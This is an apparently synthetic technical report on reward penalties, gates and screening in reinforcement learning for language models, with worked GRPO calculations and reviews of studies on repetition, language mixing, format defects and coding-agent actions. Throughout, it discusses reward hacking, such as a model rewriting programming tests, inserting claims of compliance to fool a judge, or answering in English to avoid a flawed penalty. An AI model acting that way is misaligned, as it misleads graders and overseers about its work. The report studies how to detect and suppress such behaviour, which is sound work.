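# Rejecting unwanted behaviour during reinforcement learning, and its effect on instruction following

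## How a reward system rejects behaviour during training

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, receives a number called the reward that rates the attempt, and changes so that highly rated attempts become more frequent. Developers apply it to large language models late in training, after the models have learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate examples of good answers. The simplest kind of reward measures only success, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

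Rewarding a model only for success makes unwanted behaviour more likely, because attempts that show it score as well as those that don't. The model may mix English and Chinese while solving a maths problem, or repeat the same paragraph many times before answering. It may also pass a programming test by rewriting the test. This is an example of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the designers meant the reward to measure. Developers therefore add rules that detect a specific behaviour and then either lower the reward for attempts that show it or exclude them from training.

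Such a rule may remove the behaviour it targets. Judging whether it also makes the model better at following instructions requires some knowledge of how rewards change the model.

### The training loop

In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes the core of the procedure as sampling several answers to many questions, moving the model towards the correct ones, and repeating with the same questions. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because a checking function supplies the reward and no person has to rate the answer. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20. The function extracts the final answer, compares it with 77 and returns 1 if the two match. For code, the function runs unit tests, which compare the program's output with known results, and returns 1 if every test passes.

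One round of training on one prompt runs as follows.

1. The training program draws a prompt from a fixed collection.
2. The model produces a group of separate trajectories for that prompt. A trajectory is everything the model writes in one attempt: its reasoning, its calls to tools such as a code interpreter, and its final answer. The part before the final answer is the reasoning trace. The model samples its words with some randomness, so the attempts differ.
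3. The reward system scores each trajectory.
4. The algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group and computes an advantage, which states how far the trajectory lies above or below its peers.
5. An update raises the probability of the trajectories with a positive advantage and lowers that of the trajectories with a negative one. A larger advantage gives a stronger push.

The most common way to carry out the fourth step comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model of comparable size to estimate how well an attempt should score. GRPO drops that second model and uses the average reward of the group as the yardstick. For a group of G trajectories with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of trajectory i is

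$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around their mean. Group sizes vary. The DeepSeekMath team sampled 64 outputs per question, while many later projects use 16 or fewer.

When the reward comes only at the end of an attempt, every token (a word or piece of a word) in the trajectory receives the same advantage. If a trajectory contains two pages of sound reasoning and one unwanted sentence, a rejection rule makes all of it less likely. The update doesn't identify which sentence caused the rejection, so the model can learn the pattern only over many trajectories, some with the sentence and some without.

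The full GRPO objective also limits how much the model changes in two ways. It caps how much a single update can gain from changing the probability of any token, and it includes a KL penalty that grows as the model drifts from a stored reference copy of itself. The advantage sets the direction and strength of the push on each token's probability, and these limits hold back part of the resulting change.

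Since the formula compares trajectories only with each other, adding the same amount to every reward in a group changes nothing. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on faulty reward checks, describes two variants that address these properties. DAPO discards groups in which all rewards are equal. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so the advantage is the reward minus the group mean.

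### Judges and their errors

A reward system has to detect a behaviour before it can reject it. One kind of detector is a rule-based check, a program that tests a trajectory for some property, for example by counting words, searching for repeated phrases, or checking the format of a tool call. The other is a model judge, a language model or a classifier built on one, that reads the trajectory and scores or flags it. Rule-based checks take little compute and always give the same result on the same text. A model judge can assess properties that are hard to program, such as whether an answer is padded with praise of itself.

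Either detector can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an acceptable trajectory that the judge flags as unwanted. A missed failure is an unacceptable trajectory that the judge lets through. Work on answer checkers often uses "false positive" in the opposite sense. Gupta and Joshi, for example, use it for a wrong answer that earns a reward, which this report calls a missed failure.

Gupta and Joshi's survey suggests that rule-based answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. For example, a program that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". In one study of MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model judging the same benchmark accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Both patterns have exceptions. Unit tests are also programs,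 but they tend to accept bad code, and one trained judge of maths answers accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers while rejecting 39.2% of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of the error depends on what the checker tests and who built it. These figures all concern correctness, so the error rates of detectors for mixed languages or test tampering need to be measured separately.

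### Four forms of rejection

A *penalty* lowers the reward of a flagged trajectory by an amount the developer chooses. The amount can be large enough that a flagged success scores below an honest failure.

A *gate* sets the reward to zero, or withholds part of it, unless the trajectory meets a condition. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes one used for Xiaomi's current models. The grading system sets the reward of confirmed hacking trajectories to zero, then recomputes the group's mean, spread and advantages. If it computed the advantages first, it would still compare the clean trajectories with the hacks' inflated scores.

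*Screening* removes flagged trajectories from the update, so they are neither rewarded nor penalised. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) lists negative reward and dropping the example as alternative responses to a flag.

*Filtering before RL* removes examples of unwanted behaviour before reinforcement learning begins. Many developers first train a model to imitate example responses, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. If those examples include unwanted behaviour, the model has already learned it when reinforcement learning starts. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compares filtering with penalties. In one experiment, the researchers subtracted a flat penalty whenever they detected hacking during reinforcement learning. In another, they removed all hacking examples from the supervised data and then ran the same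 reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. With filtered data, hacking stayed near zero throughout and the true reward settled at about 0.78. With penalties, the true reward recovered and kept improving during training.

The filter can only remove habits that the examples would have taught, but a model may also discover a behaviour through exploration. In the environments built by Wong and colleagues, reward hacking appeared without any fine-tuning on examples of it, so a filter would have had nothing to remove.

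### One group of eight trajectories

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at one prompt. Three succeed without unwanted behaviour. Two succeed but show an unwanted behaviour, such as a long passage of repetition, and the judge flags both. The other three fail, without repetition. Each success receives a reward of 1 and each failure receives 0.

With no rejection rule, the rewards are five ones and three zeros, with a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of about 0.484. Each success therefore gets (1 − 0.625) / 0.484, or about +0.77, and each failure gets −0.625 / 0.484, or about −1.29. The table gives the same calculation for three of the rejection rules. It omits filtering before RL because that changes which trajectories the model tends to produce but doesn't change the scoring.

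| Rule | Clean successes (3) | Flagged successes (2) | Failures (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| Gate | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Penalty of 2 | +1.12 | −1.44 | −0.16 |
| Screening | +1.00 | no update | −1.00 |

Without rejection, the update strengthens repetitive successes exactly as much as clean ones. Nothing in the signal favours dropping the repetition.

The gate gives flagged successes a reward of zero, the same as failures. The advantage of each clean success rises from +0.77 to +1.29, because only three of the eight responses now count as successes, down from five. This strongly pushes the model towards solving the problem without repetition, but doesn't teach it whether a repetitive correct answer is better or worse than a wrong one.

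A penalty of 2 lowers the reward for flagged successes from 1 to −1, making them the worst trajectories in the group. It also brings the group mean almost down to the failures' reward of zero. The failures' advantage therefore moves from −1.29 to −0.16, and the update barely discourages wrong answers. In this group, a penalty above 2.5 would push the mean below zero and give plain wrong answers a *positive* advantage. At a penalty of 4, that advantage is +0.24. Doubling a penalty to remove a behaviour faster may thus weaken or even reverse the training signal for correctness in groups where the behaviour is common.

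Screening leaves six trajectories, three with a reward of 1 and three with a reward of 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. These rewards give the model a balanced signal about correctness but no signal about repetition. Removing the flagged trajectories stops the update from reinforcing them, but it does not teach the model to avoid them. Repetition can decline only indirectly, as correct trajectories without repetition become more likely.

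A penalty of 1, equal to the reward for success, gives flagged successes a reward of 0, as the gate does. The two rules produce identical advantages in this group, but only because every flagged trajectory was a success. If one of the three failures had also been repetitive, the penalty would have lowered its reward to −1, while the gate would have left it at 0. Its advantage would have been −1.89 under the penalty and −0.77 under the gate. A penalty can therefore discourage an unwanted behaviour even in failed attempts, where the reward is already 0 and a gate cannot lower it.

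The rules differ more on hard prompts. If the model never solves the problem cleanly, a group might contain five flagged successes and three failures. A gate makes all eight rewards zero, so the model learns nothing. Screening leaves only the three failures, which have equal rewards, so again there is no update. A penalty of 2 still produces a signal, with −0.77 for the flagged successes and +1.29 for the failures, which moves the model away from the unwanted behaviour and towards ordinary wrong answers. That may be acceptable when the behaviour is test tampering, but it is harder to defend when the flag means a few words in the wrong language.

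The effect of a judge error also depends on the rule. If the judge flags the two repetitive successes in the original group but also wrongly flags one of the three clean ones, the wrongly flagged trajectory gets an advantage of −0.58 under the gate and −1.12 under the penalty of 2, while screening removes it from the group. If the judge instead misses one of the two repetitive successes, that trajectory gets the full advantage of a clean success under every rule: +1.00 with the gate, +0.90 with the penalty and +0.87 with screening. Screening therefore does the least harm to a wrongly flagged trajectory and the heavy penalty does the most, but none of the three rules protects against unwanted behaviour that the judge misses.

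*OR Else* (2026) notes that GRPO estimates vary with how a program computes the standard deviation. The numbers above come from dividing the sum of squared differences by eight, the number of trajectories. Dividing by seven instead would change +0.77 and −1.29 to +0.72 and −1.21, but the signs and the ordering would stay the same.

### How researchers measure instruction following

An instruction usually combines a request with constraints, each of which is a single checkable requirement. For example, "Explain photosynthesis in at most 100 words, without commas" contains one request and two constraints. The most common benchmarks in this field differ in who or what checks the constraints.

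*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a short program can verify. It covers 25 kinds of instruction, including word counts, required or forbidden keywords, number of paragraphs, output in a given data format, and no commas. Each of its 541 prompts contains one or more of these instructions. IFEval measures both the share of individual instructions that a model follows and the share of prompts in which it follows all of them. In the first results, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of instructions but followed every instruction in only 76.9% of prompts.

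Even these simple checks sometimes give the wrong result. One instruction asks the model to end an email with the words "P.S. I do like the cake". A model that puts the sentence in bold has complied, but the asterisks that mark bold text prevent an exact string match, so the program records a failure. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a strict score and a loose score. For the loose score, the program repeats the check after removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these, and counts a success if any version passes. The loose score accepts the bold sentence, but it can also accept a response that exceeds a word limit, because deleting the first line may bring the response under the limit.

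By 2025 many models, including very small ones, scored above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models had adapted to its 25 constraint types, and they wrote a second benchmark, IFBench, to test this. It adds 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, to 300 prompts written by real users and absent from public datasets. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the leading models, scored below 50%. Only the constraints were new, while the task and scoring method stayed the same, so the gap is good evidence that IFEval scores overstated the general skill. A claim that a training rule improves instruction following is therefore more convincing when the models are tested on constraints that the training did not include.

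Neither benchmark checks whether the response answers the request. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* that a response can ignore the question and still receive full marks. They add that the evaluation service Artificial Analysis nonetheless rates instruction following by IFBench constraint scores alone.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for requirements that are too loose for a program to test. It contains 1,645 dialogues from human experts, who also wrote a rubric for each, listing up to 20 criteria that a good final response must satisfy. Some dialogues consist of a single complex request. Others run over several turns and test whether the model still follows earlier instructions, or whether it obeys the standing instructions that a developer places at the start of a conversation.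 The experts kept only prompts on which a model had failed. OpenAI's o3-mini judges each criterion separately, and a response succeeds only if it meets all of them. GPT-5, the best model in the original comparison, averaged 77.9%.

This broader coverage relies on a judge that makes mistakes. He and colleagues compared the judge, o3-mini, with human experts on a separate set of responses and found an F1 score of 0.723. F1 combines the share of a judge's verdicts that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. A difference of a point or two between models on AdvancedIF could easily reflect the judge's biases.

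### Why a gain after training does not show that the rejection rule caused it

Technical reports typically give a benchmark score from before reinforcement learning and another from after it, which does not show how much of the change came from any rejection rule used in training. AdvancedIF's own training experiment has this limitation. He and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with rubric-based rewards, and its AdvancedIF score rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. Early in the project they had noticed the model inserting sentences that could mislead the judge, such as "all instructions are followed", so they added two criteria to every rubric. One required the response to be clean, without artifacts such as verbose self-evaluation, and the other required it to be complete. The reward was 1 only when a response met every criterion, so a response that failed either new criterion could not earn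 it.

The 6.7 points, however, reflect the combined effect of new prompts, synthetic rubrics, a specially trained judge, the all-or-nothing reward and the two extra criteria. He and colleagues removed the two criteria in a further run and report that the artifacts and overlong responses came back. This is fair evidence that the criteria suppressed the behaviours they targeted. But the paper describes this result only in words and examples, with no benchmark score for the run without the criteria, so it is unclear how much, if anything, they contributed to the 6.7 points.

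Reinforcement learning on constraints produces large gains in instruction following without any rule against unwanted behaviour. Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for the number of constraints it satisfied, which raised its score from 82.4 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 28.9 to 45.9 on IFBench. If they had also penalised repetition, a before-and-after comparison would have shown much the same rise, and a careless reader would have attributed the rise to the penalty.

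A score can rise even when the reward contains no information. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, and the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose noticeably. The same procedure did little to improve Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, or made it worse. The paper's title points to data contamination, meaning that the model had already seen test problems in earlier training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers another explanation, based on coin-toss rewards: if a model can already produce useful behaviour in response to the prompt, some of the random updates may make that behaviour more usable. Under either explanation, the improvement comes from the model and its input, not from the reward rule. These experiments concern mathematics, and it remains open how far the effect extends to instruction following, but they show that a higher score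 after training is weak evidence about the reward rule used.

An ablation, in which researchers remove one component and leave the rest of the training unchanged, would be better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison because it shows what each component contributes. *VerIF* (2025) contains one for judges. The full system, which checks some constraints with programs and others with a language model, scored 84.5 on IFEval. The score was 76.2 without the programs and 74.7 without the language model, so both judges contributed. On a second benchmark, CFBench, the full system scored 72.0, compared with 73.0 without the programs and 59.0 without the language model. The programs therefore helped only on IFEval, which is itself graded by programs.

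Testing a rejection rule takes two runs with the same starting model, prompts, number of steps and basic reward, one with the rule and one without. Both runs need to be repeated, because reinforcement learning can turn out very differently when only the random seed changes, and a single run of each would not show this. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with a simple pass-or-fail judge in which five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

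## Penalties for repetition, mixed languages and broken format

Visible defects in the text are the easiest behaviours to reject, because a program can detect them without judging whether the reasoning is sound. Examples include a phrase repeated fifty times, a Russian word in an English solution and a missing answer line. Several developers have published their rules for such defects. Two studies from 2026 also measured whether the trained models followed an explicit instruction about which language to reason in.

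### Repetition and garbled text

Hou, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *T1*, trained open models from the Qwen and GLM families on mathematics. They used programs to detect repeated word sequences, text beyond a maximum length, mixed languages and garbled characters, and gave a reward of −1 to any response with one of these faults. Fluent but meaningless text also began to appear during training, so they added a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Responses that pass every check keep their ordinary reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

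The rule replaces the reward, whereas a penalty in the strict sense subtracts from it. A repetitive response therefore gets −1 whether its answer is right or wrong, which is less than an ordinary wrong answer gets. In the earlier example of eight trajectories, both flagged responses were correct, so the rule gives the same rewards as the penalty of 2. Hou and colleagues compute the advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other responses, without dividing by the standard deviation, but the update still hardly discourages wrong answers.

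The rule's stated purpose is to keep training from collapsing. Repetition can start in several ways, including from a learned reward model that overrates it, but T1's method adds another risk because it relies on wide exploration. The model writes 64 responses per prompt at a high sampling temperature, which makes improbable words more common, and an extra term in the objective encourages varied word choice. These settings help the model find new solutions but also produce more nonsense. Lowering the temperature to 1.0 or below didn't help, because training often collapsed after a few steps. Hou and colleagues suggest that a model that has started to repeat itself rarely samples a coherent response at low temperature, so it cannot recover. A group of 64 repetitive responses would also produce no update, because their rewards would all be equal.

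They tested the rule with an ablation on Qwen2.5-14B, training once with the penalties and once without.

| Training step | Overlong responses, with penalties | Overlong responses, without | MATH500 accuracy, with penalties | MATH500 accuracy, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0% | 0% | 78.6% | 79.0% |
| 80 | 2.6% | 4.1% | 80.1% | 79.2% |
| 120 | 1.6% | 16.3% | 81.2% | 76.4% |
| 160 | 0.7% | not reported | 81.2% | not reported |

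The two runs' accuracies stay within a point of each other for the first 80 steps. They separate only after about step 100, when the run without penalties starts to produce very long responses. This supports the claim that the penalties stabilise training, but gives little reason to think they improve a run that is already stable. The ablation switches off all the penalties together, so it doesn't show which of the rules on length, repetition and mixed languages caused the difference. The test set contains only mathematics, and the paper's other benchmarks cover mathematics and science, so T1 provides no evidence on instruction following.

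Repetition is also hard to detect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained several models to reason in Greek and tried three measures of looping. They discarded all three because the scores tracked the length of the text, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.95. A penalty based on such a measure would partly penalise long reasoning. They also applied a repetition penalty to models after training, which suppressed loops in both the original model and the version trained on Greek. The original lost 0.4 points of accuracy, which is within the noise, while the Greek version lost 9.7. They attribute the Greek version's loss to its use of repetition in working through a problem. This experiment doesn't measure what a penalty in the reward would do, but it suggests that some repetition may be useful.

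### Bonuses and penalties for language

*Magistral* (2025) describes the first reasoning model from Mistral, a French developer. In early experiments with no rule on language, the model often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words in one response. The text was coherent, but Mistral wanted the model to reason in the user's language. It translated 10% of its English training problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian, and added a bonus of 0.1 for using a consistent language.

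To award the bonus, a program first removes formulas and code from the problem, the reasoning and the final answer. A small text classifier then identifies the language of each, and the response earns the bonus if all three match. The bonus is one of four parts of the reward:

- A gate on format comes first. The response must contain exactly one marked block of reasoning, and the answer must appear in a prescribed form, such as a box for a mathematical result. A response that fails gets 0 and no further grading. A response that passes gets 0.1.
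- A correct answer adds 0.9.
- A consistent language adds 0.1.
- A response that approaches the maximum length loses up to 0.1.

Leaving length aside, a correct answer earns 1.1 if it is in one language and 1.0 if it mixes languages. Under the published rule, the language bonus doesn't depend on correctness, so a wrong answer in one language would earn 0.2. The bonus is too small for the model to gain by sacrificing correctness for consistency. The format requirement is much harsher, because a correct solution without the required box earns nothing.

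The effect of such a small bonus depends on the algorithm. Suppose all eight responses to a prompt are correct but two mix languages, so six earn 1.1 and two earn 1.0. Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is only 0.043 here, giving advantages of +0.58 and −1.73. The 0.1 difference in reward then has the same effect as the difference between right and wrong answers would in a group split six to two. Mistral doesn't divide within each group, so the advantages start at +0.025 and −0.075. It later rescales them across a whole batch of prompts, so the bonus remains small relative to the reward for correctness.

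Mistral reports that these changes were enough for the model to follow the user's language closely, with little mixing, and that it could also reason in languages outside the translated set. The team checked this by talking to the model in several languages, and the paper gives no adherence rate. None of the paper's ablations removes the language bonus. The bonus is one of three possible causes, because every prompt also began with instructions to write in the user's language, and the model practised on the translated problems.

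*Magistral* reports accuracy by language. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the model solved 73.6% in English, between 65.0% and 69.3% in the five other European languages, and 63.7% in Chinese. Mistral suggests that the restriction on reasoning language may explain the gap, but adds that the model it started from had a roughly similar one. The restriction is therefore a weak explanation. On Mistral's corrected internal version of IFEval, which tests instruction following, the model scored 86.8 before reinforcement learning and 87.4 after it. This 0.6-point gain reflects the whole training run, and no evidence links it to the language bonus or the format gate.

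Xiaomi had less success with a penalty for mixing languages. *MiMo* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter predecessor of the MiMo-V2.6 models. When the team applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, it mixed languages, so they added the penalty to the reward. This didn't fully remove the problem, and the team found that it also created a risk of reward hacking, with the model answering in English whatever the language of the question.

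The detector causes this problem. Finding Chinese characters in an English response is simple, but detecting improper English in a Chinese response is difficult because formulas and code legitimately contain English words. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 10% of acceptable Chinese solutions and no English ones. With a penalty of 1, a correct Chinese solution would receive 0.9 on average and a correct English one 1.0, so the model could raise its reward by switching to English. In principle, Mistral's procedure avoids both the false flags and the incentive to switch, because it removes formulas and code before classification and gives no bonus to an English response to a Chinese question.

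The *MiMo* team observed language mixing during development but gives no figures, so it's unclear how often the mixing persisted or whether the model ever settled into English. The paper's training recipe rewards only accuracy, with no format reward or length penalty. Before RL, the team also removes mixed-language examples from the supervised fine-tuning data.

### Correctness-only, additive and gated rewards

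In *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed comparison of language rewards. They count a response as delivered only if it reaches the correct answer, reasons in the requested language and finishes. The test has 70 competition problems in each language, with 16 attempts per problem. The main score is the share of problems with at least one delivered response, averaged over Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian.

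The released version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, scored 35.7%. It solved most problems in every language but reasoned in English when the question was in Spanish, French or Arabic. Supervised fine-tuning on about 43,000 solutions in six languages raised the score to 84.6%, but it also increased the share of attempts that failed to finish from 4.7% to 21.1%. Most of the unfinished attempts were loops, including one in Arabic in which the same sentence occurred 442 times.

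Li and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning with three rewards. Let C be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let ℓ be a score from 0 to 1 for how far the response is in the requested language. The rewards are

$$R_{\text{corr}} = C$$

$$R_{\text{add}} = 0.7\,C + 0.3\,\ell$$

$$R_{\text{gate}} = C\,(0.7 + 0.3\,\ell)$$

All three runs also used the same penalty for overlong responses. Without it, the formulas give these rewards:

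| Response | Correctness only | Additive | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, requested language | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, other language | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Wrong, requested language | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Wrong, other language | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correctness-only run went back to English. Only 8.7% of its attempts were in the requested language, and its score fell from 84.6% to 15.4%. The reward did not favour English over other languages, but it did nothing to preserve the behaviour learned in fine-tuning. The additive reward ended at 83.4% and the gated reward at 81.7%, so including a term for language preserved the behaviour.

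The evidence for the gate comes from training. Under the additive reward, a wrong answer in the right language earns 0.3, and at the end of that phase 63.1% of all positive reward in the recorded attempts went to wrong answers. The gate's formula guarantees that this share is 0%. Li and colleagues conclude that the model was collecting the language credit without solving the problems, and that the gate forces it to solve them to get the credit.

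The 63.1% is weaker evidence than it seems. If every attempt is in the right language and 15% are correct, the additive formula gives an average of 0.15 per attempt to correct answers and 0.255 (0.3 × 0.85) to wrong ones. Wrong answers then receive 63% of the total because the problems are hard. The additive reward also does not necessarily encourage wrong answers. The runs used Proximal Policy Optimization, where the advantage is the difference between the actual reward and the reward that the second model predicts. Once almost every attempt receives the 0.3 for language, the prediction includes it and it no longer affects the update. The rewards for different attempts then differ only by correctness, as they do under the gate. The fine-tuned model already used the requested language in 99.4% of test attempts, so the two reward formulas could differ only slightly in effect.

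The final scores are consistent with this reading. The additive model scored 1.7 points higher than the gated model, a difference of six out of 350 combinations of problem and language. Fourteen of the 70 problems also appeared in the training set for reinforcement learning. Without them, the additive model scores 80.4% and the gated model 78.2%.

These figures don't establish that the additive reward is better either. The gated run continued the additive one, from step 200 to step 1,000, with half the maximum response length and twice the batch size. Each run used a single random seed. The share of training attempts that were both correct and in the requested language rose from 20.5% late in the additive phase to 43.8% late in the gated phase, but several hundred more steps could have produced that rise without the gate. A fair test would train two copies of the same fine-tuned model, one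 with each reward, and give them equal training.

The language term did not noticeably reduce accuracy. The correctness-only model, which reasoned mostly in English, was correct on 60.5% of attempts, and the gated model on 60.1%. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which accuracy did fall when researchers prompted models to reason in the user's language or suppressed mixing within a bilingual model's reasoning. Their own measure allows some mixing, since a response passes if at least half of its sentences are in the requested language.

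Looping almost disappeared, although no reward targeted it directly. Unfinished attempts fell from 21.1% to 0.3% in the correctness-only run and to 0.5% in the gated one. A loop uses up the response limit without reaching an answer, so it earns no correctness reward and incurs the length penalty. This suggests that a length penalty and a reward for correct answers can together remove repetition without a separate detector. T1's ablation is consistent with this, because the run that degenerated had no length penalty, though the other penalties had also been removed.

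Removing the loops did not produce more correct answers. Single attempts gave a correct answer in the right language 60.2% of the time before reinforcement learning and 60.0% after the gated run. Wrong answers in the right language rose from 18% to 39%, as attempts that would have looped ended in a wrong answer instead. Li and colleagues argue that a short wrong answer takes less compute than a loop and that the user can check it or ask again. They concede that a confident wrong answer may mislead someone more easily than an obvious failure.

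### Obeying an instruction about the reasoning language

A model that reasons in Russian when the question is in Russian may be following an instruction, or it may be copying the language of the question. Li and colleagues ran a smaller test to distinguish the two. They gave the model 30 English problems, each followed by a request to reason in another language, and sampled four attempts per problem. The table shows how often the model reasoned in the requested language.

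| Version of Qwen3-4B | Chinese | Spanish | French | Arabic | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.0% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 94.2% |
| After gated reinforcement learning | 0.0% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 9.2% |

The gated model reasoned in the requested language in at least 99.2% of attempts, for all five languages, when the problem was also in that language. It almost never did so when the problem was in English. "Reason in Russian" was the only such instruction that had previously worked on English problems, and compliance with it fell from 94.2% to 9.2%.

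A likely reason is that the problem and the instruction were in the same language in every training prompt, so a model that ignored the instruction and matched the problem's language still received the full reward. The published figures cover only the gated model, so the loss could come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from this reward. In either case, the model scored near 100% on adherence but failed to follow a plain instruction. Training with this reward on prompts where the two languages differ could teach the model to follow the instruction, and testing whether it had worked would also require such prompts.

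Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran a similar test in Greek and found a modest change in the other direction. Their first recipe for supervised fine-tuning used Greek reasoning for Greek questions only. The resulting Qwen model ignored the instruction to reason in English on all 1,000 Greek test questions. After they retrained it on pairs of each Greek problem and solution with its English original, it followed the instruction 44.8% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised that rate to 53.9%.

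The gain of 9.1 points was smaller than the target Kirouane and Petrocheilos had set before training, and much smaller than the gain from changing the supervised data. They caution that even the 44.8% may be due more to returning English reasoning to the training examples than to a restored ability to follow instructions. The model followed the opposite request, to reason in Greek about an English question, more often, in 83.7% of cases before reinforcement learning and 85.7% after.

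Results also differed by model family. With the same paired data and the same test, compliance with the English instruction rose to 62.5% in a model based on OpenAI's Gpt-OSS-20B but stayed at 0.0% in two models based on NVIDIA's Nemotron line. A rule that works on one model may therefore have no effect on another.

The two studies also disagree on whether a model keeps reasoning in the requested language when it is rewarded only for correct answers. In the Greek study, 98.2% of reasoning traces were still in Greek, but Li and colleagues found that the requested language almost disappeared. A language reward is evidently needed only in some cases. The Greek experiment used a much larger model and one added language, while Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on six languages. Neither study varied these factors, so the reason for the different results isn't known.

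### Missing answer lines and leaked answers

Format defects relate more directly to instruction following, because the prompt usually specifies the required format. In the Greek study, the prompt asked for a final line with "The answer is" followed by the answer. After supervised fine-tuning, the Qwen model left out this line in 24% of responses. In 3.5% of responses, the answer appeared in the part of the output reserved for reasoning.

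Reinforcement learning reduced the missing lines to 2.5% and the leaks to 0.0%. Kirouane and Petrocheilos set the experimental plan and the thresholds for success in advance. They also trained a control with random rewards, in which neither defect improved. This rules out the possibility that further training of any kind would have repaired the format.

The missing line also distorts measurements of accuracy, since a grading program may miss a correct answer that is in the wrong place. On Greek mathematics problems, the fine-tuned Qwen model and the original scored almost the same among responses that included the required line (95.8% and 96.0%), but the fine-tuned model scored much lower across all responses (83.3% and 92.9%). A training rule that repairs the format could therefore produce a large gain on such a benchmark without improving the model's mathematics. The model would still be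 following one instruction better, but this would be little evidence that it follows other instructions better.

The share of missing lines is sensitive to the random seed and to evaluation settings. When the researchers repeated supervised fine-tuning with three random seeds, the share was 3%, 10% and 41%. The comparison before and after reinforcement learning started from one fixed model, so it avoids that source of variation. During the evaluation, a new baseline showed only 1.1% missing lines instead of the expected 24%, because a default setting had switched off the reasoning trace. The researchers had to discard four hours of output. If they had used that baseline, the repair would have looked like a slight deterioration.

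They found another fault while checking their grading program for use as a reward. Greek writes seventeen thousand five hundred as 17.500, with a point where English has a comma, and the program read it as 17.5. Of six answers in this form from the released Qwen model, it marked five correct ones wrong. This changed the benchmark score by less than half a point. The error would be more harmful in a reward, because every update would favour English notation over Greek. Xiaomi's language penalty had the same kind of one-sided error, and a test suite of only English responses would have missed both.

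### Whether to judge reasoning traces at all

Rules on language usually apply to the reasoning trace as well as the final answer. The general objection is that rewarding or penalising the trace can make it a less reliable record of how the model reached its answer. OpenAI stated in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that it does not show reasoning traces to automated graders.

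Taken literally, that practice excludes Mistral's bonus and the language rewards of Li and colleagues. But Kirouane and Petrocheilos argue for training models to reason in the user's language because a Greek speaker who cannot read English cannot check or correct reasoning in English, however faithful it is. Developers who want readable traces without judging them during reinforcement learning can still remove mixed-language examples from the supervised data, as Xiaomi did, and reward only the final answer. The model may then lose the language it has learned, as it did in Li and colleagues' correctness-only run as soon as the reward stopped depending on language.

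## Penalties on the actions of coding and tool-using agents

An agent's trajectory contains actions as well as text. A coding agent searches files, edits them and runs tests, and it can do any of these badly even when there is nothing wrong with the text it writes. Checking actions also avoids part of the dispute about reasoning traces, because a program can detect a forbidden command without reading the reasoning behind it.

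Two projects from July 2026 penalise actions in different ways. The Chinese company Kuaishou used both programs and a model judge that assesses engineering practice to train its coding model KAT-Coder-V2.5. The RLVP method penalises an action only if a program can show that the action broke a rule.

### The rule-based reward of KAT-Coder-V2.5

KAT-Coder-V2.5 repairs real code repositories through a harness, the software that passes a model's commands to its tools and returns the results. Each repair task has two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests expose the bug and should pass after the fix, while pass-to-pass tests already pass and should continue to. The KwaiKAT Team (2026), in *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, describes a rule-based reward with three parts:

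- The core task score carries the most weight. The agent earns it only if every test in both sets passes.
- Penalties for bad practice apply whether or not the task succeeds. Programs look for tool calls that fail because of missing or wrong parameters, calls placed inside the reasoning field, repeated calls to the same tool in one turn, too many parallel calls, and debugging files left behind. They also look for repeated and garbled text.
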